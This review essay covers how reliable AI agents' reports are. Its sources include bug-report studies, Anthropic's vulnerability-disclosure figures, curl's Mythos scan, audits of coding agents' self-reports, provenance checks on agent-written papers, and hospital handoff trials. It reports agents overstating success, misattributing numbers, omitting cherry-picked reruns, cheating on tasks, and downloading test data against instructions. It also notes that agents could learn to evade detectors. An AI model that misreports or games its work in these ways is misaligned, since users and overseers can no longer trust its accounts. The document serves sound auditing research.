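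The same analysis casts some doubt on how much a missing software version matters. Reports that failed to name the affected component had lower odds of confirmation (odds ratio 0.67), and so did reports without trigger conditions (0.79) or reproduction steps (0.83). Missing details of the environment, which include the version, made no difference (1.01). Maintainers may ask for the version when they need it, which would take them time but not change whether they confirm the report.

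Maintainers can confirm that a fault exists and still reject parts of the report. In valid reports, they rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes, regardless of who wrote them. When the text made clear that AI had generated a reproducer, they rejected it 23.53% of the time, compared with 5.14% for other reproducers.

That comparison rests on only 34 AI-generated reproducers, eight of which maintainers rejected. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, but its size is very uncertain. It need not contradict the good result for AI-assisted reproduction, because the two figures measure different things. A report can describe a real fault but include a broken test for it, and a maintainer who knows that AI wrote the test may check it more strictly. The 34 cases also go back as far as 2024, whereas Stenberg was referring to recent reports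 when he said that AI often produces good reproducers.

Maintainers also increasingly use AI to judge reports. They used it for 0.07% of their replies in 2024 and 6.88% in August 2026, mostly to examine code and suggest fixes. Some of the confirmations in the later data may therefore depend on one model's assessment of another model's report.

### Anthropic's disclosure figures

A bug tracker contains only the findings that somebody chose to send. Anthropic publishes figures that begin earlier, with everything its Claude models flagged while searching open-source code for security flaws. Much of that search uses Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company at first gave only to selected partners. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

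| Stage | Findings | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any checking |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Findings that the firms judged real |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Findings sent to maintainers after a firm had confirmed them |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings sent without that check |
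| Total reported | 5,087 | Both routes together |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer responded |
| Patched | 629 | Findings that maintainers have since fixed |

Most of the 5,087 disclosed findings were not among the 6,009 confirmed ones. About 63% of the disclosed findings went directly to maintainers, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives. More than 4,000 confirmed findings are not among the disclosed ones. Some are duplicates, and others are waiting because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

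Firms judged 6,009 of the 6,376 findings to be real faults, which gives the 94.2% that Anthropic calls the true-positive rate. The 6,009 include faults that someone else had already reported and faults that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because the code is not typically reachable or the project does not undertake to guard against that kind of attack. A maintainer still has to read and close a duplicate report. The rate is therefore a fair measure of how often Claude identified a real fault in this group, but it overstates how often a report would be useful. Anthropic describes the rate as only one proxy for impact and notes that a firm may have marked a finding wrongly.

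The rate also cannot be used to estimate that nearly 30,000 of the 31,590 candidates that no firm has reviewed are real flaws, because the firms did not examine a random sample. Anthropic prioritises findings that look critical or high in severity, and claims of grave flaws might hold up more or less often than claims of minor ones. The published totals do not show which. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred of the remaining candidates would answer the question at modest cost.

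In May the company made a narrower projection. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical, and reviewers had upheld that rating for 62.4% of the 1,752 they examined. From this, Anthropic projected that the 6,202 findings would include nearly 3,900 such flaws. The projection applies the rate only to findings with the same rating, but it still assumes that the reviewed ones were typical.

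The number of patches understates how many findings are real. Only 12% of the reported findings have a fix so far, but many reports are recent, and a real flaw can wait months for an overloaded volunteer to fix it. An acknowledgement shows only that a maintainer responded. The totals don't include how many findings maintainers judged to be real, which would be the figure to compare with the firms' 94.2%.

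Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The ledger is a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In September it contained 202 fixed findings and 247 that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates, which led Garrity to doubt the true-positive rate, then 91.4%. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a withdrawn finding need not be a false alarm. Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when somebody edits its details and it receives a new entry, according to the company's *About this dashboard* (2026).

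Garrity's evidence about duplicates is stronger. He found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. In November Anthropic lowered its count of direct reports, which had been nearly 5,000 in October, after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other findings. Some maintainers had presumably received two reports of the same flaw.

### Three sets of severity ratings

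Claude rates the severity of each finding before anyone else sees it. The firms then rate the findings they review, and some maintainers publish their own ratings. No public comparison covers all three sets of ratings for the same findings, but three separate comparisons measure other ratings against Claude's.

| Who checked Claude's rating | Findings compared | Claude rated high or critical | The other assessor did |
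|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, May | 1,752 that Claude had rated high or critical | 100% | 62.4% |
| Firms, November | 1,868 in the ledger | 76.6% | 75.5% |
| Maintainers, September | Those with both ratings | 91.5% | 51.3% |

In the November figures, Claude and the firms gave the same rating in 88.0% of cases. Most of the disagreement was at the top of the scale. Of the 302 findings that Claude called critical, the firms called 170 critical. Overall, the firms lowered 169 of Claude's ratings and raised 56. So Claude sometimes understates a problem, which Stenberg says human reporters hardly ever do.

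Selection probably explains part of the difference between May and November. The May figure includes findings that turned out to be false, and real ones that turned out to be minor. The ledger includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports the serious ones first, so findings that a firm had downgraded were less likely to be included. Newer models may also have become better at rating severity. If the firms could see Claude's rating when they set their own, this would also have increased agreement.

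Garrity reports that maintainers agreed far less with Claude's severity ratings. Maintainers usually give a severity only when they publish an official notice of a flaw, so they had already accepted these findings as real. Even so, they rated barely half of them high or critical. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude does not have when it rates a flaw. On this evidence, the agent's severity label is a reasonable guide to a security firm's rating but a poor one to the project's decision. A maintainer would learn more from a sentence about who could exploit the flaw and under what conditions.

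### Five confirmed flaws at curl

One of the projects Mythos examined was curl. Somebody with access to the model ran the scan on the project's behalf and sent the maintainers a report on 6 May 2026. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that, after several hours' work, curl's security team confirmed one vulnerability, which was of low severity. Three were false positives, because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. The team considered the fifth "just a bug".

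According to its note on method, the report included a finding only after the model had rechecked it against the source code, so "confirmed" referred to that recheck. Stenberg found the word "a little amusing" from an AI system. To a maintainer, it suggests that somebody has reproduced the flaw or that the project has accepted it, and neither had happened.

Curl's result of one upheld finding out of five is hardly comparable with the 94.2% figure. No outside firm had filtered the curl report. A firm might also have counted the ordinary bug as a true positive, since it was a real fault. And curl is among the most heavily checked programs of its kind, so the easy flaws were already gone. One in five is close to curl's normal rate. Liu and colleagues report that the share of submissions curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen below 5% before the project ended its bug bounty in January,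 and had recovered to around 16% by April.

The rest of the report described about twenty bugs that it did not claim were vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes that it explained them very nicely, with barely any false positives, and the team began fixing the ones it agreed with. So the model was good at finding bugs but poor at judging which ones mattered for security. That judgement depends on what curl promises its users, and checking the findings against the documentation would have exposed the three false positives.

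The scan also shows that a short list of findings proves little about what remains. The report stated that it had covered all the minor protocols, all the file parsers and much else. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes a later release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium and 14 of low severity, found in a community effort after the Mythos scan. One had been in curl for 25 years.

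### A review of findings outside software

Staff at a medical research centre at the University of Illinois Chicago have to document what became of the scholars the centre once funded. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes an agent that Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues built to search databases and the web for each scholar's grants, posts, media coverage and effects on medical practice or policy. The agent attaches a source to each finding and drafts one-sentence summaries of the scholar's impact. Two evaluation staff members separately reviewed all 507 findings on ten scholars, opening the sources and accepting, editing or rejecting each finding.

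Both reviewers kept 414 of the findings, or 81.7%, and accepted 75% without change. Findings about careers were the most reliable, and both reviewers kept 96.7% of them. They kept only about 65% of the findings on community and policy impact.

Of the 93 findings that at least one reviewer rejected, 45 had a problem with the source. In 33 cases the page was not authoritative, in eight there was no source, and in four the link was broken or led to the wrong place. Another 22 findings were not impacts. For example, the agent had presented an opinion article as expert testimony and routine clinical care as a benefit to the community. In 16 more, the scholar's part in the work was too small to claim. In many of these cases the agent had found something real but overstated it, as the curl report did when it listed an ordinary bug as a confirmed vulnerability.

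The reviewers often disagreed about what to reject. Both rejected only 31 findings, and only one reviewer rejected another 62. They agreed on 88% of all findings, but they would have agreed on about 78% by chance because each kept the great majority. Arvan and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, meaning the reviewers achieved 43% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Much of the disagreement was about what counted as a completed impact and how to credit grants. In the bug-report study, each report has only one recorded outcome, so nobody knows how often a second maintainer would have decided differently.

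Reviewers worked quickly, which is another reason not to assume that the findings they accepted were correct. The median review took 14 minutes per scholar and covered a median of about 45 findings, which leaves less than 20 seconds per finding to open a source, read it and decide. That may be enough time to confirm a job title, but it is hardly enough to judge whether a study changed medical practice. Arvan and colleagues compare the 14 minutes with 15 hours to assemble a record by hand, but staff estimated the 15 hours rather than measuring it.

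Neither reviewer added a finding that the agent had missed. The agent was designed to propose too many findings so that people would only need to remove some, and reviewers working through a list have little occasion to notice what is missing. The team tested for omissions only with scholars' profile pages, which are easy to verify. The agent found as many of the known pages as a person searching without AI (82%), but fewer than a person working with a chat assistant (76% against 85%).

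## How often reports misstate the work: audits against the record

A maintainer who confirms a reported fault seldom learns whether the agent did the work it described. To find out, an auditor has to look for the command, output or file that supports each claim in the report.

### A random sample of reports

Yang and colleagues audited reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to share. They drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each session that had a usable one, and kept the 435 reports that described work on a task. One researcher labeled these reports by comparing them with the conversation and tool records that came before them, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those 162 contained more than one.

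Under the labelling rules, a missing test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. When the relevant evidence was gone, the researchers left the claim unresolved, and they counted a report with only unresolved problems as having no unfaithful claim. The true share of reports with an unfaithful claim in this sample may therefore be higher.

The researchers did not measure how many of the 162 reports contained an error that would lead a reader to a bad decision, and that share may differ from 37%. In one sampled report, the agent got a count wrong, but its comparison of directories was still usable.

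### What agents get wrong

Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of errors agents make using a different set of cases, so the percentages below do not describe the 435 reports. They started with 1,221 passages labelled as inaccurate self-reporting in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They kept the cases in which a user objected to a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. For 339 claims, the records showed what had gone wrong.

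| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent gave assurance that a plug-in would start normally, but had tested it only with a stand-in for the real program |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had added four |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed missing output on a rule that a tool prints no closing message in trial runs, and the user produced a trial run with that message |
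| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check on the old one |

The numbers add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to two categories.

The agent overstated success in several ways. In 110 claims, it said something was complete when an identifiable part was missing. In 71, the code failed under a condition that the agent had promised it would handle. In 56, the agent treated a successful step as proof of its intended result, as with the plug-in, which hung as soon as the user tried it.

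Overstated success probably makes up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of those in this collection, because users are more likely to notice it. A user can discover that a feature doesn't work by trying it, but a wrong explanation of why an old fault occurred may never be noticed, especially if the fault has gone away. Nobody then objects, so the case doesn't enter the collection.

### The upload that went to the wrong place

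The agent that passed 225 tests and wrote "Done" shows how a false claim can be based on true ones. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project from one branch, a named line of versions, in a particular copy of the code. Here the branch was in an outside contributor's copy, but the agent uploaded its work to a new branch in the project's main copy.

| What "Done" implied | Did the records support it? |
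|---|---|
| The agent had merged the changes | Yes |
| The merged code passed its tests | Yes, all 225 |
| The agent had uploaded the result | Yes, to the main copy |
| The pull request now contained the result | No, it still pointed to the contributor's unchanged branch |

The agent inferred from a successful upload that the work had reached the pull request. More tests would not have exposed the mistake, because the code was fine. The agent could have caught it by opening the pull request, which is how the user noticed that it still showed conflicts. The agent first tried to fix the problem by uploading the work again under the branch name it expected, but the pull request did not change. It then discovered that it had the wrong copy, uploaded the work to the contributor's copy, and confirmed that the pull request pointed to the new version.

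A faithful report could have read: "Merged, and 225 tests pass. I uploaded the branch to the main repository and have not checked the pull request." It would have been hardly longer, and the user would have known where to look.

In the cases that Yang and colleagues could trace, users sent a mean of 4.29 further messages to deal with the problem. The median was three, and about one case in ten took nine or more. The agent's own recorded time averaged 12.71 minutes, with a median of 5.57. These times exclude the gaps between an agent's output and the user's next message, when users read and test. They include finishing the omitted work, so part of the time would have been needed even if the agent had reported accurately. The contributor's branch, for example, needed that upload whatever the agent had reported.

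Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction will be annoyance that the software still didn't work. All these problems come from errors that somebody noticed. If a developer had accepted "Done" and closed the session, the error would have affected whoever next relied on the pull request.

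### Checking reports automatically

Few developers will do this comparison by hand for every report, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that does it using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the trajectory up to that point, but none of the user's later complaints. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each one with the records, and returns a verdict with its evidence and reasons. The four categories guide what it looks for. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

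They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. The published percentages work out to these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, here 421 of 463, or 90.93%. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the program flagged, 421 of 484, or 86.98%. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is low if either one is low. Here it is 88.91%. The same calculation for the faithful claims gives 97.21%, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The averaging matters because faithful claims are far more common. A program that never flagged anything would classify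 about 79% of these claims correctly, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44%.

In one report that the simple request passed, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls. The code used a "Load more" button instead, and FaithDetector flagged the difference.

About one in eleven of FaithDetector's alarms was false. In one false alarm, the agent had reported that installing packages created a file. The trajectory showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded in the same directory. The researchers accepted the claim because the installer normally creates that file. FaithDetector rejected it because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The stricter standard is defensible, but applying it throughout would flag many ordinary, correct statements.

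It also missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, so a report it doesn't flag still needs checking when the decision is important. The detector may be somewhat less accurate than these results suggest, because the researchers scored it against their own labels, which they acknowledge may share its errors. They also warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector could learn to evade it.

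### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Agents now write research papers as well as code, and readers of the papers usually see even less of the work. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) audited papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on fifteen open problems in the computational and physical sciences. The benchmark's organisers released the 135 submissions along with the agents' working files. A language model judge had passed only 21 of the submissions for research integrity.

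That pass rate depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model grade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12, while the first had passed six. The first judge often found that the paper did not match the work. For example, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or claimed ten repetitions when nine were done. The first judge rarely found overt cheating, such as results typed directly into the program.

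To see where unsupported numbers came from, the researchers checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Excluding 45 that were settings or extraction errors left 211 actual results, of which 158 were traceable to the right source. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and six did not appear at all. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers found that about 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. In one paper, the agent reported the standard method's score as the score of its new method. In another, it reported a standard deviation, which measures how much results vary, as an error rate.

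Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that such agents mostly misattribute real numbers and seldom invent them, but another of their results makes this less certain. When they changed the last digits of reported numbers to create false values, 88% of these also matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore usually match something by chance, and the researchers would have classed it as misattributed. One multiplier of 1.57, for example, appeared in the files only as the number of seconds a step took. Cases like the swapped scores are stronger evidence of misattribution, because the stored value measures the same thing for a neighbouring experiment.

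Searching the files for a reported number is a poor test of whether it is supported. In the hand-checked samples, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. An auditor needs to check whether the number belongs to the result that the sentence describes.

The researchers wrote a program that tests this without using a language model:

1. It extracts each number from the paper, apart from whole numbers, together with the words around it or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
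2. It collects the values in the agent's result files with their labels. It ignores the agent's prose and code, because writing a number in a note does not show that an experiment produced it.
3. It finds every stored value that rounds to the reported number.
4. It scores how well the label of each match fits the words around the number in the paper.
5. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are the same number shifted slightly up or down. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

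The score in step 4 is the number of shared words divided by the product of √(different words across both texts) and √(words around the reported number). If nine words surround the number, the label has four, and three appear in both, the two texts contain ten different words and the score is 3 ÷ (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. The program certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than that of every decoy. The decoys guard against files with so many similar values that almost any number would match a plausible label.

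In one paper, the agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than all the decoys, so the program certified the number. In another paper, the agent gave 0.1000 as the result of a method. That value occurred 24 times in its files, but the best match was a training setting that scored 0.11, and the program did not certify the number. The human reviewers also judged that it came from the wrong source.

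In the hand-checked samples, 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified were traceable (92%). It reaches this rate by certifying only about a third of the traceable numbers. In the papers that the researchers held back for the final test, 19 of the 31 numbers it left uncertified were traceable, so anyone who read "not verified" as "false" would have been wrong about most of them.

The program fails to certify some good numbers. When a sentence reports several results, each result's label matches only some of the words, which lowers the score. In a dense table of similar results, a decoy may match as well as the real number. Sometimes a line in a log fits the wording better than the correct entry does. A number that appears nowhere in the files is not necessarily invented, since the agent may have quoted it from earlier literature or calculated it while writing. A certified number can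 still come from a badly designed experiment.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. Of the 52 numbers outside the tuning set that both methods accepted, 51 were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the program certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review.

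### Write-ups that mislead by omission

A report can mislead even when every number in it is traceable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for training language models, with 3,000 hours of processor time each. When they struggled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. In its transcript, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's write-up left them out.

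Both agents also overstated the novelty of their methods and barely acknowledged earlier work that their reasoning had drawn on. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored best by partly rebuilding the published human method that the test used for comparison. It never mentioned that method in its account, although it had searched the code for the method's abbreviation. Anthropic found a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5.2 when teams of experts used it on biology problems. The model overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work, according to its system card (the testing report that accompanies a new model), which thezvi quotes in the commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

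Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups by Sol and Fable 5 were not directly untrue. This is a problem for the audits described so far, which start from what an agent has claimed. A provenance check could well approve the best score from many reruns, because that score does come from a real run of the method. Readers would also need to know how many runs there were, which the Eclipse Foundation's proposal would require agents to state, along with the number of retries. The Epoch AI test involved only a handful of agents on a single task, so it cannot show how common such omissions are.

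In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in research reports to see whether AI auditors would find them. They took 50 claims from each of three research systems, including their own, and altered 25 to make the results look better. The auditors had to identify the altered claims using each system's stored records. The strongest auditor achieved an F1 of 0.965 on the researchers' own system, which organises its records into linked checkpoints, and lower scores on the other two. With only the reports, its F1 fell to between 0.14 and 0.32.

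For one planted error, the researchers deleted a coding agent's warning that it had used the same validation data to choose its final model and to evaluate it, a practice that tends to make a model look better than it is. All three auditors that examined the altered report missed the omission. The evidence was still in the records, but it was scattered across separate experiments, and nothing left in the report prompted the auditors to piece it together.

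Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who could question an audit agent found an average of 3.5, and the four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25. But the groups were tiny, and the researchers were testing a system they had built. An audit agent also found a problem that nobody had planted when it traced some of the system's predictions to test data that the system had downloaded against instructions. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the work.

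### Whether newer models misreport less

Tang and colleagues provide the longest series of observations. They used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 22.58% involved the agent misreporting its own work. From February 2025 onwards, objections of all kinds became less frequent, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

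This does not show that agents misreport more than they used to. The share can rise because other errors, such as faulty code, are declining faster. The mix of tools also changed. Misreporting was more common in command-line tools (26.66% of episodes) than in code editors (20.36%), and most command-line sessions came from the later months. Within each type of tool, the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

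Tang and colleagues could also count only misreports that developers noticed and objected to in writing. There were about 3,600 of these, so at most 18% of sessions contained one. Yang and colleagues examined one report per session and found unfaithful claims in 37% of them. The samples differ, since only part of Tang's collection comes from SWE-chat, but the gap suggests that many misstatements pass without comment.

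In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary of its code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's (2026) review of Fable 5's June 2026 system card. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on an earlier card, also describes improved honesty, especially when the model works as an agent.

Tang and colleagues note that the SWE-chat sessions date from January to April 2026 and that nearly 95% of the responses labelled by model came from Claude models. Yang's 37% therefore mostly describes models older than Fable 5. If the improvement in Anthropic's test carries over to ordinary work, the current rate should be lower. Repeating the audit on recent sessions would measure the change.

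OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", but the passage quoted in Buntz (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives no rate. The evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. METR also estimates the length of task, measured in human working hours, that a model completes half the time. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

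A model's record on one kind of report is a poor guide to its record on another. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their provenance program on 99 submissions, and it certified 63% of the numbers in Sol's papers, more than for any other agent except GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5 had a low rate of dishonest code summaries, but the program certified only 8% of its numbers, the lowest share among the nine agents. Fable 5's true share of traceable numbers is certainly higher, because the program misses so many. But in the hand-checked samples, the program matched no larger a share of Sol's traceable numbers than of the other agents', so Sol's files do not seem to be easier to match. Part of the difference may come from the software each agent ran in, which varied between companies.

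## Do templates and feedback improve reports? Trials and comparisons

Templates and feedback might prevent some of the errors that audits find after a report is written. The strongest evidence that they work is from hospitals, where the reports come from people rather than AI systems.

Doctors in training, called residents, hand their patients over at every change of shift. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested a handoff programme called I-PASS in nine children's training programmes in the United States and Canada. None of the nine had a standard handoff beforehand. The name lists the fields of the template:

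| Letter | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I | Illness severity | How sick the patient is |
| P | Patient summary | What led to admission, the course in hospital, the current assessment and the plan |
| A | Action list | What the next doctor has to do |
| S | Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then |
| S | Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor sums up what they have heard |

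The breakdown of the patient summary comes from *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*. The recipient must use the last I-PASS field to show that they received the message.

The researchers counted errors at each hospital for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then counted for another six months at the same time of year. A research nurse went through the medical records and orders five days a week and collected incident reports from staff. Two physicians then decided whether each incident was an error and whether it had harmed the patient, without knowing if it came from before or after the change.

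Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Harm not caused by error barely changed (3.0 before and 2.8 after), which is consistent with the improvement coming from better handoffs rather than from patients who were easier to treat. Spoken handoffs took 2.4 minutes per patient before and 2.5 after.

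The study had no comparison hospitals, so its design cannot establish that the programme caused the drop (The Hospitalist, 2015). However, the hospitals started the programme in three waves between 2011 and 2013, which makes a single outside event a less likely explanation. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant reduction, and errors involving medicines and procedures did not change.

### Which part of I-PASS helped

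The fall in errors followed a programme with seven parts, and the template was only one of them. Residents also attended a two-hour workshop, did an hour of role play and worked through a computer module. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback using standard forms, and the hospitals put up posters to keep the programme going.

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector, O'Toole and colleagues, 2023) describes a later study of the programme in 32 hospitals and a wider range of specialties. Outside teams coached the hospitals for 18 months and reviewed their results every month. Adverse events fell by 47%, according to Harvard Medical School's *Improved hospital handoffs cut adverse events almost half*, although the hospitals received much less money and administrative help than in 2014. But the residents reported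 the adverse events themselves, whereas in 2014 nurses had searched the records, so comparing the 47% with the earlier 30% cannot show that coaching works better than workshops.

A 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues, summarised in *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, gives the clearest hint that the form itself matters. After a hospital introduced a structured electronic tool, compliance with the handoff format rose from 73% to 96% and communication errors fell by half.

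Fuller handoffs do not always bring a measurable gain for patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eighteen months after the programme began, eight of the nine elements tracked were still better than before, but readmissions, urinary infections and blood clots had not changed significantly. Those outcomes depend on much besides handoffs, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, found improvement in every element. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* leaves open whether the gains would last among experienced doctors.

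None of these studies compared a group given only the template with a group also given observation and feedback, so we can't separate the template's effect from that of observation and feedback.

SBAR, another common hospital template, has four fields: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Bishop and colleagues cite studies that link both templates to fewer reported errors, but give no figures for SBAR. They also note that in SBAR the sender interprets the patient's condition, while a template used by air traffic controllers lists only facts, such as the runway in use, and the incoming controller interprets them. An agent's report probably needs both facts and interpretation, kept separate.

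The hospital figures shouldn't be applied to AI reports, because much of the effort in I-PASS went into getting busy people to use the format at all, and a language model will do that every time. The harder problem is making sure that what it writes in the fields is true.

### Reconciling a worker's account with the log

A template cannot correct a faulty memory. Bishop and colleagues tried to correct it by combining a worker's own account with the system's records. Thirteen students had ten minutes in a game laid out like a hospital ward to fetch items for five patients and carry messages. A two-minute memory task interrupted them halfway. They then had five minutes to write a report for a successor. The game's log recorded movements, pick-ups and deliveries but not what the patients said, so only the player knew the patients' requests.

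The method turns the two accounts into one report in five steps:

1. A program converts each log entry into a simple fact, such as "Lily is in Room 1". A language model rewrites the player's report as facts of the same form.
2. The method matches people, items and places across the two sets. If the player wrote only "someone in the west hall", a language model works out who that was or marks the reference as ambiguous.
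3. It compares the facts. A fact in both accounts counts as confirmed. If the accounts put Lily in different rooms, the method keeps both versions and marks a conflict. Each fact carries a label for its source.
4. It removes facts that later events have overtaken. "Lily needs medication 1" disappears once the log shows that she received it.
5. It sorts the remaining facts by room and person, and a language model writes them up.

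The last step removes the source labels, so the recipient gets ordinary prose and cannot tell which statements rest on the player's memory or where the two accounts disagreed. Bishop and colleagues propose displaying this information and letting the outgoing worker see the conflicts in time to correct them, but they have tried neither.

The researchers scored each report by estimating how much searching it would save a successor. A vague location earned partial credit, equal to 1 minus the share of possible rooms that remained. For example, if a patient could be in any of five rooms and the report narrowed this to two, it earned 1 − 2/5, or 60% of the full credit. They scored false information separately, by estimating how much searching it would waste.

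The reconciled reports saved a median of 549 units of search effort, compared with 159 for the players' own reports. False information wasted a median of 46 units in the reconciled reports and 136 in the players' reports. The researchers also had the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write reports directly from both accounts. These reports saved about as much effort as the reconciled ones, but their false information wasted 180 units. They repeated the players' mistakes and added statements that neither account contained.

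That advantage disappeared with a stronger model. Direct summaries by GPT 5.6-terra saved more effort than any of the reports by GPT-4.1-mini, with no increase in false information. For a current system, the remaining reason to reconcile the accounts first is therefore that an auditor can look up each recorded conflict and see where a fact came from, which a direct summary does not allow.

The scores are estimates from a model of search effort. No recipient used any of the reports, so it is unknown whether they would have helped a successor finish the game faster. The log was always accurate, unlike hospital records. It also had deliberate gaps, so adding a person's account may help more here than in a workplace with better records.

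Reports that gave only the outstanding needs and the locations relevant to them had about the same estimated value as exhaustive reports, in far fewer words. This supports the maintainers who want brevity. However, about 35% of the clauses in the players' reports were advice, such as to deal with one patient at a time. The method was built to extract facts about the current state and left out most of this advice, as would a template made up only of checkable facts.

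### AI-drafted clinical notes and structured radiology reports

Bishop and colleagues summarise three studies of language models used on real hospital handoff notes, which found that the drafts save time but contain errors. Hartman and colleagues compared AI-written emergency department notes with physicians' notes and concluded that the AI notes could be useful but needed careful safety evaluation before use. Genes and colleagues had emergency staff review AI summaries, and the staff found omissions and mischaracterised facts. Chen and colleagues introduced AI-assisted nursing handoffs at several hospitals in Taiwan, and documentation took less time. Nurses had to verify the drafts, so the result does not show how safe unchecked drafts would have been.

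Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, had a model choose one of 150 templates for each free-text report and copy the report's content into the right fields. The model produced 2.4 million structured reports, all of which followed the field structure of their templates.

Five residents then corrected 920 of the structured reports field by field and left 88.7% of the 24,638 fields unchanged. This figure slightly overstates the system's performance, because it includes fields that correctly contained only "not mentioned". The residents left only 7.6% of the reports on ordinary X-rays and 25.6% of those on CT scans entirely unedited.

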